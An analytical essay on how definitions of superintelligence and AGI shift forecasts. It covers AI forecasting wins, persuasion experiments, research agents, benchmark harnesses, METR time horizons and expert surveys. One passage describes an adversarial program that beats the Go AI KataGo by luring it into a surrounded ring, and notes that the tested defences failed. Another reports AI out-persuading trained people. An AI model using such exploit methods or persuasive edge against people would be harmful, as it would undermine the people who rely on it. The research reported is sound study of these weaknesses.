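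On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. That July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had matched "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on a regularly updated set of questions.

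Parity here means that the researchers couldn't detect a difference, and one tournament win doesn't show a large lead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI equals the best human forecasters. Its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has little reason to play down their success.

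He also says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If so, some people in the Cup used AI, and the result is closer to OpenAI's definition than to Bostrom's. But nobody recorded who used which tools, so we can't tell whether the winner beat the best AI-assisted forecasters or mostly people working without AI.

Betting markets are another indirect test, because the people who set the prices can use any tool they like. According to Hindustan Times, FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the Cup, let its AI look for bets where the market seemed wrong, and made 6% on $100,000 between June and September. That is encouraging for the AI, but a few months of modest profit could be luck. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. This could also reflect luck, since we would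 expect to hear about the luckiest people as well as the most skilful.

The winning systems also depend on people, which the rankings don't show. Start-ups choose which data to buy, which models to combine and how the models should debate a question. Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled specialist data. The system may work alone once the tournament starts, but it wouldn't have been as good without its designers.

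People may also still be able to improve the forecasts themselves. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, miss connections and can't open certain web pages. People could help with the last problem simply by copying a page into a document. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a more serious weakness with conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Tests about a year earlier found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. Governments and companies often need conditional forecasts because they want to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another.

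The prediction about forecasting has not clearly failed, because AI has matched the best people but does not have a large lead over them. But the prediction now looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025. The version about teams with simple tools is still untested, because no such team competed against an AI working alone in these contests.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something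 unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters took part in a separate experiment, in which the AI did slightly better. Measured within each experiment, coaching reduced its lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points. No individual in the first two experiments was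 reliably more persuasive than the AI.

None of these people had AI help while persuading anyone. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The coached debaters had learned from an AI but had to write every message themselves. The experiments therefore compare AI with unaided people and don't include a human–AI team.

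The results do hint at how a person working with an AI might fare. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and the AI made about 37 claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with 12 when restricted. A debater who could paste in an AI's text would have as many facts available, and would probably close most of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether she would do better than the AI alone, which depends on whether her changes were worth the time they took.

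The fourth experiment used real money. The people being persuaded had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI faced 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with donations after an unrelated chat.

When the researchers followed up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also couldn't detect any effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

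These results contradict the general idea that AI can't out-persuade trained people, at least in writing and between strangers. They are less conclusive about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned persuading people to act against their own interest. Giving a few pence to charity costs the donor something, but most donors probably think the money is well spent. Persuading someone to send their savings to a fraudster would be a much better test, but no ethics committee would approve it. The human persuaders also worked alone and without automated tools, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident that AI would not outperform teams that had them.

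### Research inside AI companies

All these tasks take minutes or hours and end with an answer that somebody can score. Research is different because part of the work is deciding what to try next, and a wrong choice may not become obvious for days. The best-known figures on how much people still contribute to research come from the AI companies themselves.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

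If those tasks would have failed without help, the human contribution is very large, because the agents alone would have completed fewer than half as many. But an intervention could be a brief answer to a question that the agent might have worked out for itself. The figure also leaves out any tasks that people spoiled by intervening, because it covers only successes. It is still more believable than most company statistics, because a company advertising its agents has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much help they need.

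Anthropic reported in the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The increase suggests that the division of labour is changing quickly, but the figure doesn't measure what people add. A trainee surgeon can lead an operation while a consultant watches and speaks only once, to stop her cutting an artery. Even if Claude led all the work, its supervisors might still prevent an occasional disaster. Its share could also stay at 26% while the people leading the rest slowed things down.

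Evidence from outside the companies is limited. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. Anthropic could measure the human contribution more directly by letting Claude finish some randomly chosen projects without supervision and comparing the results with the rest. That would also remove the people who watch for dangerous behavior by Claude, so the company has good reason to try it only on projects where a serious mistake would do little harm.

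## Uneven ability and the meaning of "nearly every task"

An AI can outperform every expert at most parts of a job and still need a beginner's help with the rest. In Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain profile, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Definitions of superintelligence address this unevenness by requiring an AI to outperform humans at "most", "virtually all" or "all" tasks. An AI with uneven abilities can meet the "most" requirement many years before the "all" requirement.

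### A hundred tasks

Suppose the best experts score 100 points on each of 100 tasks, and an AI scores 200 on 95 of them and 40 on the other five. The AI beats the experts at most of the tasks but not all. Whether it beats them at "virtually all" tasks depends on how many failures the phrase allows, and few definitions give a number. The AI Futures Project does, setting the threshold at 95% of remote-work jobs.

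The AI's average score is

(95 × 200 + 5 × 40) / 100 = 192

If the AI scored zero on the five weak tasks, its average would still be 190. Anyone who saw only the average would think the AI was nearly twice as good as an expert and couldn't tell whether it had five weaknesses or none.

The next table gives invented dates for when later versions of this AI overtake the experts.

| Wording | Tasks the AI must win | Year it does so |
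|---|---|---|
| "Most" | 51 | 2027 |
| "Virtually all", if that means 95% | 95 | 2030 |
| "Virtually all", if that means 99% | 99 | 2036 |
| "All" | 100 | 2045 |

The 18-year gap between the first and last rows comes entirely from the AI's uneven ability. If the AI had the same lead or deficit on every task, it would overtake the experts at all 100 in the same year, and all four wordings would give the same date.

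The percentage also depends on how a researcher divides the work into tasks. Suppose the 95 tasks the AI wins are all done at a computer, and a second researcher groups them into 19 broader tasks of five each and leaves the other five alone. The AI now wins 19 out of 24, or 79%, with the same abilities. A developer could also raise the percentage by splitting the tasks its model does best into smaller ones.

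### When one stage holds up the rest

A few remaining weaknesses can matter much more than their number suggests if the work can't go ahead without them. Suppose a project has ten stages of a month each, and each has to finish before the next can start. AI makes nine of them a hundred times faster, but people still have to do the tenth at their usual speed. The project then takes

9 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.09 months

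so it runs about nine times faster than before, not a hundred. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

| Stages that AI makes a hundred times faster | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 |
| Five | 5.05 months | 2.0 |
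| Eight | 2.08 months | 4.8 |
| Nine | 1.09 months | 9.2 |
| Ten | 0.1 months | 100 |

Automating the tenth stage makes more difference than automating the other nine. Until that happens, improving AI at the other nine hardly helps. If AI did them a thousand times faster instead of a hundred, the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9 times.

Companies can partly get round a slow stage. The staff who used to work on the other nine stages could all move to the tenth and run ten projects at once. The company would then finish many more projects a year, although each would still take over a month. It could also redesign the work to need less of the slow stage.

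METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. By Amdahl's law, AI could double the pace by making half of the work almost instantaneous and leaving the other half unchanged, or by making all of it twice as fast. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the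 acceleration.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, consists of small games that come with no instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write each turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the history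 when it becomes long.

The choice of harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

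There are good arguments for both harnesses. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and the Provider Adapter puts the model closer to their position. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. On a list of 100 tasks, these games would count as a win or a loss depending on which harness the judge allowed.

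With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still learn from fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Some mathematics tests are also no longer useful for measuring progress because models have little room left to improve their scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and describes the test as saturated. Such a test covers only problems whose answers somebody could prepare in advance, so it doesn't measure whether a model would choose a worthwhile problem to work on.

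### Half the time or four times out of five

An AI can also be uneven within one kind of work, succeeding at some tasks and failing at others that take a person just as long. METR summarises this with "time horizons". It pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

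Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's values for several recent models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

For Opus 4.6, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon about tenfold. In METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubles every six to seven months, though among more recent models it has doubled about every four months. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes between one and two years, so a forecaster who requires 80% reliability should expect a given horizon to arrive one to two years later than a forecaster who accepts 50%.

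That conversion is rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) also warns that its 80% figures aren't fully independent of its 50% ones, because it takes both from the same simple curve.

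A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed at some two-hour tasks every time and fail at others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

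Even 80% is too low for many jobs. If a job consists of ten tasks that must all go right, and nobody corrects mistakes, an AI that succeeds at each task 80% of the time will finish the job correctly only about 11% of the time. At 98% per task, that rises to about 82%. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But it can't yet measure a 99% horizon, because doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. A definition that requires an AI to beat experts "reliably" may therefore set a standard that nobody can currently test on long tasks.

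### Good engineering, poor judgement

Much of the remaining unevenness seems to be between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. Developers can train a model on millions of programming or mathematics problems because software can mark the answers, but they have no software that can judge whether a research question was worth asking.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example, in two case studies. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model and further credit for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the results as if reviewing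 them for a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were similar to those of the human researchers, but they abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

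Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew they were reading an AI's work. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways, so the failures weren't peculiar to one model. Nobody has published such a test of GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues had also asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. The agents didn't, which shows how hard it is even for specialists to predict an AI's weaknesses.

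More recent tests also found weak judgement in models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their results on checkable tasks continued to improve exponentially.

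AI ability varies widely even within technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's own use of AI, reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to customers. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the others, an agent would complete all three about 7% of the time.

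### Equal to experts on paper

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Hundreds of experts helped build it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it soon after its release, but that AI's effects on the economy were still muted in February 2026.

Slow adoption could explain part of this. But the Epoch AI article also describes its writer's attempt to hand over three of his own tasks, and the AI systems of the time did none of them well enough. One was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, a tedious job that usually takes him two hours. An agent managed the main text but made up the footnotes. He gave AI an even chance of being able to do the whole task by mid-2028. The systems he used are now several generations old, and OpenAI calls Astra the best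 model in the world at using a computer, so that weakness may already be gone.

His other argument doesn't depend on which model he used. When AI takes over one part of a job, another part becomes the bottleneck, possibly one nobody had listed. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions. If AI wrote better questions than they do, their main contribution would be noticing which answers deserved a follow-up. AI would then outperform them on a benchmark of podcast preparation, but they would still be needed during the conversation.

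### A weakness that an opponent can learn

Ordinary testing can also miss a serious weakness. KataGo is a Go program that plays better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it at normal Go. Its best-known trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

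In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They examined a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the trick, trained another repeatedly against new attackers, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same surrounding trick.

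Whether such a weakness should count against a claim of superhuman ability depends on whether the task involves opponents who would look for it. An AI that forecasts rainfall has no opponent searching for its errors, but one that approves bank transfers faces fraudsters, thousands of whom could use a flaw once one of them had found it. When a task involves opponents like these, an AI's average result against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to whether it is better than a person.

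### Do the gaps close or move?

One reason to expect unevenness to disappear quickly is that many gaps have already closed. Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games within months of their release, once it had better memory software. Between March and October 2026, the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 13% to 35%. AI also seems to be improving at a similar rate in its weaker and stronger subjects. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but Epoch AI reports that they were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, computer use would take about three years to reach the level AI had already attained in software. If most gaps are like this one, AI that can do "most" tasks might be only a few years from doing "virtually all" of them.

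Judgement could improve quickly too. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments never accepted a draft in the agents' own review process, and the human experts agreed with them. If AI can tell good research from bad more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected a good one too.

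The opposing view is that people keep finding new gaps as fast as AI closes the old ones. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice as AI improved and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. In Go, training KataGo against one attack left it vulnerable to another. On this view, a high score mainly shows that the test no longer reveals weaknesses, and the date for "all tasks" gets later every time somebody thinks of another task.

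The choice of tasks makes both views look better supported than they are. METR says that people who build benchmarks mostly choose tasks that AI can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. AI will tend to improve quickly on such tests, even if its progress on everything else is slow. And because testers look for failures, they will probably find some in any system, however capable.

Tasks from ordinary work avoid much of this problem. Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success on real internal tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from professionals who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference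 would still leave the benchmark estimates about three to four times longer.

The evidence so far suggests rapid progress on tasks that software can check, but there is too little of it to estimate how long progress on judgement will take. A forecaster who uses "virtually all" therefore has to decide how much of the task list requires judgement, as well as how many failures to allow. Counting the remaining gaps isn't enough to predict when people will stop being necessary, because some gaps disrupt work far more than others. An AI that can't copy footnotes delays an article by a few minutes, while one that can't tell when to abandon an experiment may waste the whole project.

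## How much the choice of definition moves the forecast

Researchers can measure how much a definition moves a forecast by asking similar people differently worded questions and comparing the dates they give. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has done this since 2016 by surveying people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, the forecast was 2047 for one question and 2116 for another, although the two questions describe almost the same machines.

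### Every task or every occupation

The 2047 date is for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 date is for "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the point when, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether automation was feasible, even if nobody had adopted it.

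HLMI covers more tasks than most definitions of superintelligence, since it includes physical work and exempts only special cases such as jury service, but machines need to be only slightly better than "human workers" to meet it. Neither question specifies which workers, or whether they may use AI. Leaving out AI use made little difference in 2016, because few workers had useful AI.

Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average reached 50%.

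| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap goes back to the first survey. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 352 researchers who replied put full automation 122 years away. The latest figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly all the systems people now argue about. About 10% of the researchers it invited replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds researchers through conferences where those companies now publish less.

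The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have come closer. Measured from the year of each survey, full automation was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024. The gap is also much smaller for early arrival. In 2023 the average respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years instead of 69. The choice of question therefore matters less to someone preparing for the possibility that AI comes early.

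### Why nearly the same machines got two dates

A hairdresser's job consists of tasks such as washing, cutting, chatting and taking bookings. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the whole job too. Anyone who answered both questions consistently would therefore put full automation no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. Grace and colleagues say the gap is surprising and that they don't know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities.

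Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the other question may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. But they would have had to expect an enormous disruption for that to explain a 69-year delay.

Before people answered the question about full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

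People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The jobs they named as likely to be automated last are weak evidence against this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management, and arts and media. Few of these jobs depend mainly on strength or dexterity, though computer scientists may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate.

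Respondents may also have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually replaced everyone, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. This seems likely, because even Sarma and colleagues, who study these surveys for a living, made the same mistake in their review of the forecasts. They write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". They also misreport the survey's definition of HLMI as machines being able to do most professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier than beating people at every task, as the survey requires.

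The 69-year gap is poor evidence about the effect of a definition, because the two definitions hardly differ. It is better evidence that a forecast date depends on what people picture when they read the question. The question's format also changes the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability for given years, and their answers put it 34 years away. Both halves had the same definition and came from the same population, so two surveys can differ by 17 years even if their respondents agree about the definition and the technology.

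### Several milestones, one forecaster

Another approach is to ask the same people about milestones that really are different. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. About 22% said that AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed. Only about 6% said the same of superintelligence, defined as being considerably better than the best experts. The poll is small, but a lower figure for the more demanding milestone is what one would expect if respondents had read the definitions.

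The AI Futures Project forecasts all its milestones with a single model, so they share the same assumptions about progress. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the model's December 2025 version gave May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Choosing one milestone instead of the other moved the date by just over three years.

The forecast dates have since moved much earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so the two milestones might be only months apart.

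The test for a Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly whether a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers "with no AIs". Like Ajeya Cotra's parity threshold, this test compares AI with unaided people, whereas OpenAI's definition is closer to what she calls supremacy.

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy, the point where AI can just about manage without people, in the next couple of years. She thinks parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, because at parity AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. On that forecast, beating people who use AI would take only about a year longer than beating people who don't, compared with two decades or more in chess, where programs weren't designing their own successors.

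Cotra's intervals, counted from 2026, put adequacy in about 2028 and supremacy in about 2031, so supremacy is two and a half times as far away. This fits her warning that changing the definition can "easily double or triple" the median forecast for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She expects machines to take over the production of AI, from mines to chip factories, later still. Mogensen and Stockton say in *Beyond benchmarks* that she expects AI to beat the best experts at any remote computer task by the early 2030s, with physical automation perhaps a year or two later.

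Definitions that depend on adoption can push the forecast date back much further. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It also gives a 50% chance that, once AGI arrives, it will take less than ten years until AI actually does half of those jobs. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore give dates about a decade apart if one calls the first event "AGI" and the other waits for the second.

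Timothy B. Lee's forecast changes by at least as much if people remain available to help. His median estimate for AI that can sustain itself without humans is 50 years. In his discussion with Cotra, he said an AI might be able to run a whole society "a decade or longer" before that if people wearing cameras and earpieces followed its instructions to do the physical work.

### Platforms and panels

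Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret, because both the people and the questions differ. On 26 July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. They also explain that a platform has to settle its questions by criteria anyone can check, and that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. This probably makes the site's dates earlier.

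The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for AGI of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, based on answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding because AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panellist gave that only an 80% chance. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

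0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%. The chance would reach 50% only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, some time after 2050. A headline that gives 2050 as the date when experts think AGI is as likely as not would therefore be too early, even by the experts' own estimates.

In the Cybernews poll, by contrast, about two-thirds of the researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The definition explains some of the difference, since matching a well-trained person at a wide range of tasks is much easier than beating the 90th percentile in every office job. But the two polls also had different respondents, were taken five months apart, and neither group answered the other's question, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap comes from the definition.

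The table sets these forecasts side by side. The dates from Cotra's intervals count from 2026.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines beat workers at every task, and more cheaply | 2042 | Feasible, even if nobody has adopted it |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | Feasible, even if nobody has adopted it |
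| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | The site's own criteria |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | The site's own criteria |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Arrival before 2100 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | None stated |
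| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 | Output of a model |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence, with twice the gap between best and median | July 2034 | Output of a model |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers beat the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
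| Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence | AI research reaches adequacy, parity and supremacy | About 2028, 2030 and 2031 | Rough guesses |
| Cotra, with Lee | AI sustains itself without people | More likely than not within 10 years | None stated |
| Lee, with Cotra | AI sustains itself without people | Median of 50 years | 10–20% chance of never |

The date given in a forecast can be either the most likely single year or the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In a note added later, the group explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still not reach a cumulative 50% until 2031. Readers who took 2027 for the median would have thought the group expected superhuman AI sooner than it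 did, and would have overestimated how much it later changed its mind.

### Differences of belief

Isolating a difference of belief requires keeping the question the same and changing the forecaster or the date. Sarma and colleagues mention a good example from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, which asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the million-dollar problems in mathematics, by 2040. There is very little room to disagree about what that question means, yet a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%.

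In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents were even more sceptical, estimating that AI would need about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems of this kind. If mathematicians accept the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in 2026, AI will have needed only three. The respondents will then have greatly underestimated progress, and no change of definition can explain the error. Their caution about other tasks may prove better founded.

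In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as saying that his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The milestone was the same, and he changed his mind mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of that by November 2026 was less than 4%.

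The estimate is uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecast also depends on the method of extrapolation. Extending the trend in self-reports of how much AI helps staff at Anthropic and other companies gives mid-2028, while keeping only the runs of the group's model that match the new estimate gives February 2027. These dates for the same milestone are more than a year apart, even though they come from people who work together and agree on its definition. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

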